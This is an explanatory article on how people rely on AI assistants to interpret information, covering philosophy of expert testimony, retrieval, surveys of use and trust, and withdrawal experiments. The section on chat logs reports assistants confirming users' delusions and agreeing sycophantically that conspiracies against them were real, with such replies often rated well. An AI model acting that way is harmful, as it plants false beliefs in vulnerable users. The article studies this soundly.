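# Epistemic dependence on AI systems: relying on language models to interpret complex information

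## What it means to rely on an AI system to interpret information

Epistemic dependence on an AI system means believing something because the system said so, when one cannot or does not check the evidence oneself. ("Epistemic" means "having to do with knowledge".) People ask chatbots what a medical study found, what a new law requires of them or why a news event happened, and often they don't check the answer. *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey across 48 countries in which 10% of people used AI chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier.

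A woman who takes a common heartburn drug might hear that a new study has linked it to kidney disease and ask an AI assistant whether the study shows that the drug is dangerous. The assistant searches the web, processes five pages of unequal quality and returns two paragraphs. She has no training in medicine or statistics, and she has to decide whether to take her pill tomorrow.

### Why dependence as such is normal

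A person who uses an AI assistant to interpret information would depend on somebody even without it. The philosopher John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) begins with a list of things he believed without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his irregular heartbeat had a particular medical cause. He could imagine how to gather the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but he could not gather it for all of them, because "intellect is too small and life too short".

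Hardwig described a case with two people, A and B, and a proposition, p. A has evidence for p. B has none of that evidence but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. For example, p might be "this drug damages the kidneys", A an epidemiologist who has studied the question for years, and B a woman who has been prescribed the drug. B's reasons concern A's training and research. Hardwig argued that they make B's belief rational even if B has not done the research, could not do it, cannot judge its merits and perhaps does not understand it. He also held that B's reasons are not evidence for p itself. He granted that philosophers could dispute this, but said that most of his argument needed only the weaker claim that B's reasons depend on A's. A chain of such appeals can be long, but it is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence.

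Hardwig found the opposing ideal, that a rational person thinks for herself, in Kant and Descartes. He replied that anyone who tried this on every subject would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who defers to experts. He even held that a patient whose doctors disagree should not read up on the illness and diagnose himself. Asking a second doctor about the first does not make the patient independent either, because he then relies on the second doctor's word that the first one knows. Experts depend on others in the same way. Hardwig's example was a particle physics article with 99 authors, which rested on roughly 50 person-years of data collection. He noted that many of the 99 would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the article.

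Hardwig conceded that his account gives people who rely on experts no method for choosing when the best experts disagree, and that they will sometimes fall for a false claim to expertise. Both concessions matter for AI because people consult an assistant to learn whom to believe, and its answers can read like an expert's regardless of how well supported they are. In the Google paper *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) start from Hardwig's observation that everyone relies on the testimony of others and ask what would justify the same trust in an AI system.

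### How an assistant arrives at an answer

*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of words. Given the words so far, the model yields a probability for each word that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. These probabilities come from training on billions or trillions of examples. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections. In a later stage, developers reward outputs that people prefer or that pass a check for correctness.

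*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. An AI assistant is a system in this sense.

A language model stores what it learned in training as numerical weights, which don't record which page the information came from and include nothing published after training ended. Retrieval-augmented generation partly makup for these limits. The system searches for documents that match the question and adds their text to the model's input, and the model uses that text to write its answer. The model doesn't have its own index of the web. Kerche and colleagues explain that such systems can turn one question into several searches, often send them to an ordinary search engine, and may then reorder the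 results by internal criteria.

A model that works this way draws on two stocks of information, its weights and the retrieved text, and the two may disagree. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey of the field, use the term for three situations:

- **Context-memory conflict:** a document contradicts what the model learned in training.
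- **Inter-context conflict:** two documents contradict each other.
- **Intra-memory conflict:** the model's own learned information is inconsistent. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), this comes to light when differently phrased versions of a question draw different answers.

How a model should handle documents that contradict each other depends on why they disagree. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts these conflicts into six types. In three of them, a document contains misinformation, is out of date or rests on faulty reasoning, and the model should find the one right answer. In the other three, the documents give different levels of detail, express different points of view or concern different things that share a name, and a good answer keeps both sides. For example, a newer safety notice on the heartburn drug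 should replace an older one, but if two doctors disagree about whether relief from heartburn is worth a small risk, the answer should include both views. On the questions with a right answer, the best scores among seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, were 68% for outdated information, 62% for misinformation and 44% for faulty reasoning. Newer models have since replaced those two models, so the scores are better evidence that the task is hard than of what assistants can do today.

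### Sources, search engines and interpreters

A source is whoever reports the information, such as the researchers who ran the kidney study or the regulator that issues a safety notice. A source's reliability is how often, or how closely, its reports match the truth.

A search engine matches the words of a query against an index of the web and lists the results in ranked order. The person then opens pages, compares them and draws her own conclusions.

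An interpreter explains information from other sources to someone else. This involves choosing what to read, deciding whom to believe when sources disagree, and deciding how confident to sound. Pharmacists, science reporters and tax advisers did this work long before AI. A search engine also influences what people read, since rank strongly affects where they click, but a plain list of results doesn't resolve disagreements between sources or assign a degree of confidence to any result.

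Words such as "decide" and "believe" are shorthand when applied to software that interprets information. Marchal and colleagues leave open whether AI systems can form justified beliefs, and argue that what matters for ethics and safety is how these systems affect people.

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, warn that AI systems may combine search, filtering, synthesis and presentation in a single interface, which leaves people fewer chances to judge the credibility of what they read. But combining these steps also helps readers in some ways. Kerche and colleagues cite earlier research in which readers understood answers better when the text moved further from the wording of its sources, although it became harder to see where each claim came from.

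The categories overlap. Google places AI-written overviews above its search results, so one page can contain both a list of results and an interpretation. A newspaper story about the kidney study interprets the study and is also a source for the assistant, so the assistant's answer may interpret the newspaper's interpretation.

### Where the heartburn answer can go wrong

Suppose the researchers found kidney disease in 13 of every 10,000 people who took the drug and in 10 of every 10,000 who did not. The rate is 30% higher among users, a difference of 3 people in 10,000. The researchers observed patients rather than assigning the drug at random, so the users may have been less healthy to begin with.

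The assistant's five pages are the journal article, the university's press release with "30% higher risk" in its headline, a newspaper story based on that release, a regulator's safety page that predates the study, and the website of a law firm looking for patients who want to sue. A sound answer would be that one observational study found a small increase in risk but cannot establish the cause, and that the woman should speak to her doctor before she stops the drug.

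| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Turning the question into search terms | The terms include "dangers", and the results lean toward pages that warn. |
| Choosing pages | The journal article sits behind a paywall, and the assistant uses the press release in its place. |
| Extracting the content | "30% higher" becomes "30% of users". |
| Weighing the pages | The law firm's site counts for as much as the regulator's, or the model's training outweighs all five pages. |
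| Setting the tone | "Causes" replaces "is associated with", or heavy hedging buries a real warning. |
| Citing | A link to the regulator follows a sentence that came from the law firm. |
| Reading the answer | The woman reads the first line, opens no link and stops taking the drug. |

Weighing the evidence by counting pages would be misleading, because four of the five carry the alarming figure but all four got it from the same study. The order of the pages can also matter. Yang and colleagues found that model summaries favored whatever came earlier in the input. An assistant can also give false reassurance, for example by relying on the regulator's old page and dismissing a real danger.

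The woman sees only the finished paragraphs, and one based on the law firm's site can read as smoothly as one based on the journal article. Researchers can't see much of the process either. Marchal and colleagues describe the way current models weigh and summarize conflicting documents as largely opaque.

### The concern as an argument

The concern about this kind of reliance has four premises and a conclusion.

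1. Many people depend on AI systems to interpret what they cannot check.
2. These systems do not weigh sources, or report them, as the sources' reliability warrants.
3. Users do not catch the resulting errors.
4. A few systems serve very many people, so those people share the errors.

Therefore, public belief becomes less accurate, or more fragile, than it could be.

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* that a model risks spreading misinformation at scale if it changes its answer as much for a fringe website as for a credible outlet, and that people's tendency to trust AI answers too much makes the risk worse. The 13 models they tested performed near chance at giving more weight to the more reliable source.

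The premise about dependence would be much weaker if people mostly asked assistants about things they could easily check, or treated the answers as a first hint. The premise about sources requires an assistant to weigh sources in proportion to their reliability, so an assistant that gives the regulator more weight than the law firm can meet it even when the regulator is wrong. This premise also covers two separate faults, weighing sources badly and misreporting them, because an assistant can weigh five pages well and still misreport what they contain.

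Automation bias supports the premise about users. Bengio and colleagues define it as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. But users can also catch an error without spotting it in the text. If the woman calls her pharmacist before she stops her pills, the pharmacist may catch the assistant's mistake.

A fault in one widely used assistant can give thousands of people the same wrong answer, even though wide use doesn't make any single error larger. If those people asked different pharmacists instead, many of the mistakes would differ. Marchal and colleagues discuss a related risk called epistemic homogenization, in which ways of framing problems and judging evidence converge because many people rely on systems with overlapping training data and similar objectives.

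### Less accurate than what

All four premises could be true even if public belief improved. "Less accurate" has to mean less accurate than what people would otherwise have used. If the standard is a perfect interpreter, the conclusion is trivial, because every assistant, doctor and newspaper falls short of it.

Without the assistant, the woman might have phoned a pharmacist or relied on the headline that alarmed her. In an invented example, 100 people have her question. Without an assistant, 20 would ask a pharmacist who is right 95% of the time, and 80 would rely on headlines that leave half their readers with the right idea. Of these, 19 and 40 people, or 59 in all, would end up right. If all 100 instead ask an assistant that is right 80% of the time, 80 end up right. The group gains overall, but among the 20 who would have asked a pharmacist, the number who end up right falls from 19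 to 16. The effect of relying on an assistant therefore depends both on its error rate and on what it replaces for each person, which may be a pharmacist, a headline or, for those who would have asked nobody, a guess.

Risk managers use a related idea called marginal risk, which Bengio and colleagues explain as the extent to which a new model increases risk beyond what existing models or other technologies already pose. Benefits also need to be compared with what is already available. Marchal and colleagues suggest that future systems could explain a doctor's jargon to a patient, check advice for conflicts of interest and propose questions to ask. Such help matters most for patients who would otherwise have none.

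Kerche and colleagues put queries about 1,901 current events in nine Latin American countries to three search engines and four language models. For local users, the share of domestic outlets among the news sources was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower with the language models than with the search engines. But the share was only 41.3% with the search engines. Testing the language models alone would have made them seem responsible for the whole shortage of local news, most of which already existed in conventional search. The study measured which outlets appeared but did not test what readers came to believe.

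Public belief is fragile when a single fault can mislead many people at once. Fragility should be compared separately from average accuracy, because both can rise together. If 100 people rely on the same assistant, and it is right on 80% of questions, it may give all of them the correct answer about a heartburn drug and then the wrong answer about the next drug. If they relied on different advisers, they would rarely all be wrong together.

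## Use, trust and dependence, and how each is measured

The first premise is that many people depend on AI systems to interpret information they cannot check. Millions of people could use an assistant every day without depending on it, because they might ignore its answers or confirm them elsewhere. People may also say they trust an assistant but not act on what it tells them. Use, stated trust and dependence therefore need separate measures. Surveys cover use and trust fairly well. There is much less research on dependence, and most of the experiments concern tasks other than interpreting information.

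### How many people use AI for information

The clearest figures on use come from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at the University of Oxford. Its *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) surveyed people in Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. Simon (2026), a co-author of the report, wrote in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024.

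The 24% comes from the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), which covered only six countries. Even if the 38% is an average over all nine, the added countries can't account for the rise. If use in the original six had stayed at 24%, the other three would have needed to average 66% to bring the overall average to 38%.

"Getting information" includes more than interpretation, so someone who asks for the boiling point of ethanol counts as a user, as does someone who asks what a kidney study means for her. In the six countries with data since 2024, 24% of respondents had used AI in the past week to research a topic, 20% to ask for advice and 18% to ask factual questions. Only 9% had used it for news, though that was three times the share in 2024.

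Many people also read AI answers without setting out to. Across the nine countries, 57% had seen AI-written answers or summaries in search results in the past week. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults, found that 60% read such summaries, 30% do not, and 10% are not sure. People who don't know whether they have read an AI summary can't report how much they rely on them, so surveys probably miss part of this use.

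In the same Pew survey, 49% of adults said they use chatbots, and 24% use them daily. In 2024 the share of users was 33%, on a slightly different question. Of all adults, 42% use chatbots to search for information and 20% use them for medical advice. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) mistakenly gave the 42% as a share of chatbot users. The share among users is about 86% (42 divided by 49). People make such mistakes too when they interpret information, and an AI assistant that drew on the news story alone would probably repeat this one.

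ABC News also reported a poll by KFF, a US health policy organization, in which 29% of Americans said they use AI at least monthly for health information and advice, up from 17% in 2024.

The wording of a survey question can greatly change the result. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 13% of adults said that they use chatbots to get news. When Pew offered four answers in August, 3% chose "often", 12% "sometimes", 20% "rarely" and 65% "never" (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). By that count, 35% get at least some news from chatbots. Growth explains little of the gap, since the same four-answer question already gave 25% in 2025. More likely, people who occasionally get news from chatbots answer "no" to a yes-or-no question but choose "rarely" when it is offered. Only 1% named chatbots as their preferred way of getting news.

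Estimates of use depend on who is surveyed as well as how the question is worded. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 and found that 93% had used a language model at least once. They cite a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC that put the figure at 58%. Enock and Margetts recruited their respondents through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies, and 89% rated their own digital skills as good or very good. They warn that their usage rates probably don't hold for the whole country.

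The UK survey also shows that a usage figure can reveal little about interpretation. Among people who used language models at least weekly, 64% did so "very often" for practical tasks, but that answer option combined writing text, coding and other work tasks with looking up facts. Someone who has an assistant polish her emails would choose the same option as someone who has it explain tenancy law to her.

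### What people say about trust

Enock and Margetts asked respondents how much they trust the accuracy of information from AI chatbots and five other kinds of source. Each person answered about two of six topics, chosen at random, so each row below represents roughly 670 people.

| Topic | Trust chatbots at least somewhat | Trust chatbots very much |
|---|---|---|
| Public services | 71% | 24% |
| Climate change | 70% | 24% |
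| Legal matters | 69% | 19% |
| Health | 67% | 18% |
| Elections | 63% | 16% |
| Personal relationships | 38% | 10% |

Most respondents who trusted chatbots trusted them only somewhat. On health, for example, about one in six respondents trusted them very much and half trusted them somewhat. Respondents trusted experts, online search, and friends and family more than chatbots, except on climate change, where they trusted chatbots more than friends and family. They trusted newspapers, television and social media less than chatbots.

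A person may use one source more often than another she trusts more, because trust is only one of her reasons for choosing a source. Enock and Margetts suggest that people may pick a source that is easy to reach and "trusted enough" over a better one that is hard to reach. Suppose the woman with the heartburn drug thinks that her pharmacist is right 95% of the time and an assistant 80% of the time, and that calling the pharmacist takes 20 minutes while asking the assistant takes one. Calling takes 19 minutes longer and raises her chance of a right answer by 15 percentage points. If a right answer is worth an hour of effort to her, those 15 points are worth nine minutes, so she asks the assistant. She should call only when a right answer is worth more than 19 ÷ 0.15, or about 127 minutes. If few of her questions matter that much, she will mostly use the assistant while truthfully telling a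 survey that she trusts the pharmacist more.

Simon's figures fit this account. When asked why they use AI, 64% of people chose the convenience of a faster and easier answer, and only 21% said it gives them more reliable information than other sources.

Other evidence suggests that trust matters more. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its yearly report on news audiences, people who trusted chatbots were several times more likely to use them for news. Use was also higher in countries where trust was higher, and this correlation was stronger than for social media. The chapter concludes that trust matters for whether people turn to chatbots for news at all. Both findings can be right if trust works as a threshold, so that people rule out sources they consider unreliable and then choose the most convenient of the rest.

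People may start using chatbots because they trust them, but they may also come to trust them after a run of answers that seemed good. In the UK survey, the odds that a respondent trusted chatbots were 3.3 to 4.5 times as high among weekly users as among everyone else, depending on the topic. (If half of the other respondents trusted chatbots, odds four times as high would mean that 80% of weekly users did.) A survey taken once can't show whether trust or use came first.

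Age differences are slight evidence that trust in chatbots and use of them do not always rise together. Among weekly users in the UK, older people were less likely to use chatbots for each of the purposes the survey covered. But in the full sample, with frequency of use held constant, the odds of trusting chatbots on elections, law and health rose by 12 to 14% with each decade of age.

Trust figures mean little unless readers know the survey question and who answered it. In the Reuters Institute's chapter, 20% of the public trusted news from chatbots, with 44% of chatbot users and 17% of non-users doing so. Simon reports 72% among people who had used AI for news. The figure rises as the group narrows to people who have already chosen the product.

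Surveys of trust also don't show what people do with an answer. A woman who stops her medication on an assistant's word and one who treats the answer as a hint for her next search could both say they trust the assistant "somewhat." In a Pew survey, 57% of people who ever get news from chatbots said they come across inaccurate information there at least sometimes, yet they still get some of their news that way. In a KFF poll, 56% of people who use AI for health information were confident that they could tell true from false, but the poll did not test whether they could. Pew also found that 28% of adults think chatbots help how informed they are, while 5% think chatbots hurt, but people who have learned something false can also feel informed.

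### Three tests of dependence

Three questions make epistemic dependence measurable:

1. **Influence:** Would the person's belief have been different if the AI's answer had been different?
2. **Checking:** Does the person have another way to check the answer, and do they use it?
3. **Loss:** What does the person lose when access to the AI ends?

Suppose the woman reads in the assistant's answer that the kidney risk is small, and she keeps taking her pill. If she would have stopped after reading that the risk was serious, the answer influenced her. If she had already decided to keep taking it and only wanted reassurance, the answer did not influence her, however often she uses the assistant. If the answer influenced her but she then phoned her pharmacist, her final belief no longer depends on the assistant alone.

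A person is epistemically dependent on an AI system when its output influences them and they don't check it. Loss concerns how hard the dependence would be to undo. A woman who believes whatever her AI assistant tells her might lose very little without it if she could go back to asking her pharmacist. A researcher who checks every AI summary against the original article is not epistemically dependent on the summaries, but after two years of using them he may read articles more slowly without them.

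### How far an answer moves a belief

Psychologists who study advice measure influence with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

Suppose a man guesses that 30% of homes in his city are rented. An assistant tells him 50%, and he settles on 46%. He moved 16 of a possible 20 points, so he gave the advice a weight of 16 ÷ 20 = 0.8 and his own guess a weight of 0.2. The weight of the advice would be 0 if he had ignored it and 1 if he had adopted it outright.

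The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first guess, because the formula divides by zero. It falls below 0 if a person moves away from the advice and rises above 1 if they overshoot it. Averages can also mislead, since a group average of 0.5 might mean that everyone moved halfway to the assistant's answer, or that half the group adopted it and the other half ignored it. If that answer is wrong, people adopt the full error only in the second case. On yes-or-no questions, researchers can instead count how many of the people who initially disagreed with the advice switched to it.

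Moving 80% of the way toward a correct figure is a good idea, so a high weight isn't necessarily a fault. The formula doesn't account for whether the advice was right, but separate measures of appropriate reliance do.

The larger problem with using weight of advice to study interpretation is that it requires an initial answer. People often ask an assistant about a new law because they have no view of it. Making them state a view first may also change the result, since people may be slower to give up an answer they have committed to.

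Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning some people to see the figure 50 and others to see 30, then comparing what the two groups believe. Random assignment makes the groups' earlier beliefs about equal on average, so these cancel out in the comparison and nobody has to state them. If the groups' average beliefs end up at 45 and 33, a 20-point difference in the answers has produced a 12-point difference in beliefs, and the average influence is 12 ÷ 20 = 0.6. This comes closer to measuring what a person would have believed had the AI answered differently. But the researchers have to give at least one group a worse answer than they could have, which is hard to justify when the question is about someone's medication.

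### Whether people have another way to check, and use it

The Reuters Institute's chapter on chatbots and news reports that 9% of respondents across 27 countries and territories used chatbots for news, and that 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original story. So a little under half of chatbot news users say they regularly open the sources. According to the chapter, people may misremember how often they click or give the answer that sounds responsible.

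The corresponding figures were 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. Far more people get news from search and social media than from chatbots, so the difference doesn't show that chatbot users check less. Among people who clicked, chatbot users were more likely than the others to say they wanted to verify the news or learn about its source.

Some ways of checking information also rely on the assistant. A third of the people who use chatbots for news ask them to assess how reliable a news source is. The answer may be good, but a user who accepts it has relied on the assistant twice, much like Hardwig's patient who asks one doctor about another.

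People can have other ways to check an AI's answer and not use them. According to Simon, people who use AI for information say that they now use news sites less and search engines less still, though both remain easy to reach. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants went two weeks without AI assistants. Some took questions to family, friends or colleagues that they would otherwise have put to an AI. They mentioned this in 8% of the written reflections on how their social lives had changed. The researchers had asked about social life in general, so the 8% counts only those who happened to bring it up. The finding shows that some users have people to ask but don't ask them while an assistant is available.

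Opening a cited medical paper does little to check an AI's answer if the reader can't understand the paper. Click counts don't distinguish that reader from a statistician who follows the link and spots a misreported percentage. A better measure would record what people did after reading the answer, including phone calls and conversations, and whether those actions could have exposed a mistake.

### What people lose when access ends

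In a withdrawal experiment, researchers give some people access to an AI system, remove it, and measure how they do without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three such experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Two used fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3 and harder ones with several steps. The third used reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college admission test.

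In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned some participants an AI assistant, which ran on GPT-5 and appeared in a sidebar. For the fraction problems, they gave the assistant the correct solutions in advance, so a participant could get an answer just by typing "answer?" After 5 to 12 problems, the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The comparison group worked without AI throughout. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on correct answers.

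| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved alone: AI group vs. comparison group | Skipped: AI group vs. comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% vs. 74% | 20% vs. 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% vs. 77% | 10% vs. 7% (not significant) |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% vs. 89% | 8% vs. 1% |

The first experiment overstates the loss. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could meet that requirement by copying the assistant's answers, so the group may have kept more people who were weak at fractions. The second experiment gives the better estimate for fractions because the researchers screened everyone with a pretest before the assistant appeared. The gap in solved problems was 6 percentage points, down from 17 in the first experiment. The evidence that people gave up sooner is weaker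 than the evidence that they did worse, since the difference in skipping was significant in two experiments but not in the largest one.

In the second experiment, participants' later scores without the assistant varied with how they had used it. The 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group, and the few who had not used the assistant solved 89%. These groups had similar pretest scores, but participants chose how to use the assistant, so some other difference between them could explain part of the gap.

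Liu and colleagues suggest that fast answers make unaided work feel slower and harder by comparison, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. Practice is a simpler explanation that accounts for at least part of the result, since the comparison group had worked through the earlier problems by hand and seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. The researchers say that, at a minimum, AI assistance takes the place of practice. They cite an earlier trial in which high school students who practiced math with GPT-4 later did worse without it, while a version built to tutor them partly prevented the harm.

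The experiments provide little evidence about interpretation. Participants could in principle have solved every problem themselves, whereas the premise concerns things that people cannot check. The experiments also did not test whether people formed false beliefs after trusting a wrong answer. Each session lasted about 15 minutes and the final problems followed immediately, so it is unclear whether the loss would disappear by the next day or grow with years of use. Reading comprehension was the task closest to interpretation, and the loss there was 13 percentage points, but that result came from the smallest of the three samples.

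Zhao and colleagues studied a longer withdrawal from ordinary use. In the spring and summer of 2026 they paid 625 US ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants. They randomly assigned 306 of them to stop for 14 days and the other 319 to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 assistant sites, and the researchers also checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores spread) more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, and the difference remained two weeks after the block ended. This effect is modest, and its exact size is uncertain because the researchers had chosen their sample size to detect effects about three times as large. The 14-day group also met more people in person.

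The two groups did not differ significantly in how long they worked each day. That suggests people managed without AI for two weeks, although the study did not grade the quality of their work. At the follow-up, the 14-day group reported feeling more competent and more autonomous, but this measure did not test their skill.

Zhao and colleagues did not measure what participants knew or believed, so the trial can't show whether two weeks without an assistant left people better or worse informed about their health, the news or the law. This effect matters most for the argument about public belief.

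Its sample also probably leaves out some people who feel unable to work without an assistant, because participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week and such people would be likely to refuse. One in five of those who agreed dropped out before the final survey. In the 14-day group, 19% of those who stayed to the end had used an assistant during the block.

### What chat logs show

Chat logs record what users do on their own, whereas participants in surveys and experiments know they are being studied. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, the researchers used language models to read the conversations. One model filtered out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger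 model rated the rest on several scales from "none" to "severe".

One scale rated what the researchers call "reality distortion potential", a conversation's potential to give the user false beliefs. About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) were rated "severe", meaning that the AI had confirmed a delusion or supplied made-up information. In the worst cases, the AI agreed with users over dozens of exchanges that their family or the intelligence services were conspiring against them.

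The researchers also looked for signs that a false belief had taken hold, such as the user acting on it. They found such signs in 0.048% of conversations, about 1 in 2,100, and consider this a likely minimum because most people don't come back to tell a chatbot what they did. They estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distortion.

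Most of the distortion came from language models agreeing too readily with what users already thought, and invented facts were rare. The false idea comes from the user, so this fault is different from weighing five web pages badly.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations with signs that the user had adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average where users had acted on the AI's advice against their own values, which they often regretted. Users may have rated these conversations lower because they noticed the regret, whereas a false belief feels true to the person who holds it. The ratings come only from users who chose to give them, and the data can't show how the same users would have rated a more accurate reply. Even so, the ratings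 are a good reason not to treat user approval as a sign that an assistant informs people well.

Dependence may be common even though these rates are low. Sharma and colleagues state that deferring to an AI is not in itself a harm. If a user defers on a question of fact and gets an accurate answer, the conversation rates as "none" for reality distortion potential. Two other scales rate how far users hand decisions to the AI, but only for moral judgments and personal choices. A separate scale for "reliance and dependency" runs from "none", for someone who uses AI as one tool among many, to "severe", for someone who cannot get through the day without it. The woman who asks one question about her heartburn drug and believes the reply would probably rate as "none" on this scale, although she depends on the assistant completely for that answer.

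Ordinary errors are also hard to see in a log. If an assistant turns "30% higher" into "30% of users", the reply still reads fluently, and a rater would have to open the study to find the mistake. The log also doesn't show what the user believed beforehand, whether she called her pharmacist afterwards, or what she would have concluded from a different answer.

Sharma and colleagues also note that they studied each conversation separately, so they could not follow a person over time. Claude's users may differ from those of other assistants, and other models behave differently. Their automatic ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but many "moderate" conversations could still have been rated "severe". They advise against treating the rates as precise.

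### Measuring dependence in a whole population

None of these studies alone measures the share of a population that depends on AI to interpret information. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 38% of adults had used AI for information in the past week, or 380 of every 1,000. The other figures in this example are invented. If half of those 380 asked about something they could not easily check, and 60% of that half consulted nothing else, 114 people remain. If 80% of the 114 would have believed something different had the answer been different, about 91 people depended on the AI for at least one belief that week. That is 9% of adults, far below the 38% who used it. Other plausible guesses would give 2% or 25%.

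A useful survey would have to measure influence and checking in the same people, because even better estimates from separate groups wouldn't show how much the two overlap. Suppose one study finds that half of users don't check, and another finds that half let the answer decide what they believe. The share who do both could be anything from 0 to 50%, because the people who never check may be the ones most influenced by the answers, or the ones who care least about them.

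A plan for doing this could have five parts.

| Part | Method | Carried out so far | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Ask a random sample of adults what they last asked an AI to explain, and whether they could have checked the answer | Surveys of use by purpose | The question about checking |
| Conversations | Ask the same people to share their chat histories | Sharing by volunteers; analysis of one company's logs | Sharing by a random sample |
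| Influence | Vary the answers that people receive and compare their beliefs | Weight of advice in laboratory studies | The same measure on people's own questions, in a random sample |
| Checking | Record which sources people open, and have them note calls and conversations in a diary | Self-reported clicks | Direct records with a diary |
| Loss | Withdraw AI for two weeks and test what people know before and after | Withdrawal with measures of loneliness, social contact and working time | The test of knowledge |

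Influence is the hardest part to measure ethically. Researchers could avoid deliberately giving people false answers by using the variation that assistants already produce. Because the software picks words partly by chance, two people who ask the same question can get answers that differ in tone or even in substance. Researchers could compare what the two believe afterwards. This would work only for questions that many people ask in much the same words, and only where the answers differ.

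To test knowledge, researchers would need to ask participants about topics they had actually looked into, using questions whose answers experts had settled beforehand. A general quiz might miss the effect, because someone who used an assistant to understand her lease would show no gain on a question about inflation. The trial would also have to deal with AI summaries in search results, which could still appear if researchers blocked only assistant sites.

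Such a trial would have to be large. Zhao and colleagues planned on 625 people to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.1 would take nine times as many, about 5,600, because the required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. At the rates they paid, participants alone would cost up to about $370,000.

Some people in a random sample would refuse to give up their AI assistants for any payment researchers could afford. Researchers could still ask everyone, including those who decline the trial, what payment they would want for two weeks without AI. The answers would roughly measure how much people expect to lose.

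## When it is reasonable to defer to an AI system

Widespread dependence on AI systems is not necessarily a mistake. Deferring means accepting an adviser's answer because the adviser gave it, and Hardwig argues that this is rational if one has good reasons to think the adviser has good reasons for the answer. A pharmacist's degree and years of practice might give a patient such grounds for trust. It is less clear what could provide them for software.

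### How a novice can choose between experts

Hardwig offered no method for choosing between experts who disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, looked for one. In his problem, two people who both claim expertise contradict each other, and a novice must decide whom to believe without becoming an expert herself. He compared her to a juror who did not see the crime but can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. He listed five kinds of evidence she might use:

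1. the arguments each expert gives for their own view and against the other's
2. agreement from other experts
3. assessments of the experts by people qualified to judge them, including degrees and licenses
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records

Novices can rarely verify an expert's argument, because only experts can check most of its premises. But a novice can notice when one expert answers every objection and another leaves some unanswered, which is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman put much less weight on quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses give them too.

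Agreement matters only if the experts reached their views at least partly independently. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, a thousand of them add nothing to his word. Goldman showed this with probabilities. Suppose advisers X and Y both assert a claim, H. Their combined word favors H by this factor, where P(a | b) means the probability of a given b:

[P(X asserts H | H true) ÷ P(X asserts H | H false)] × [P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, H true) ÷ P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, H false)]

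The first bracket measures how strongly X's testimony supports the claim, and the second measures how much Y's agreement adds. If Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second bracket equals 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that this principle about non-independent agreement is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption.

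Goldman treated credentials as another form of agreement, since certifiers license people who have mastered what the certifiers accept. He also discussed experts' interests, citing a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organizations, 38% reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

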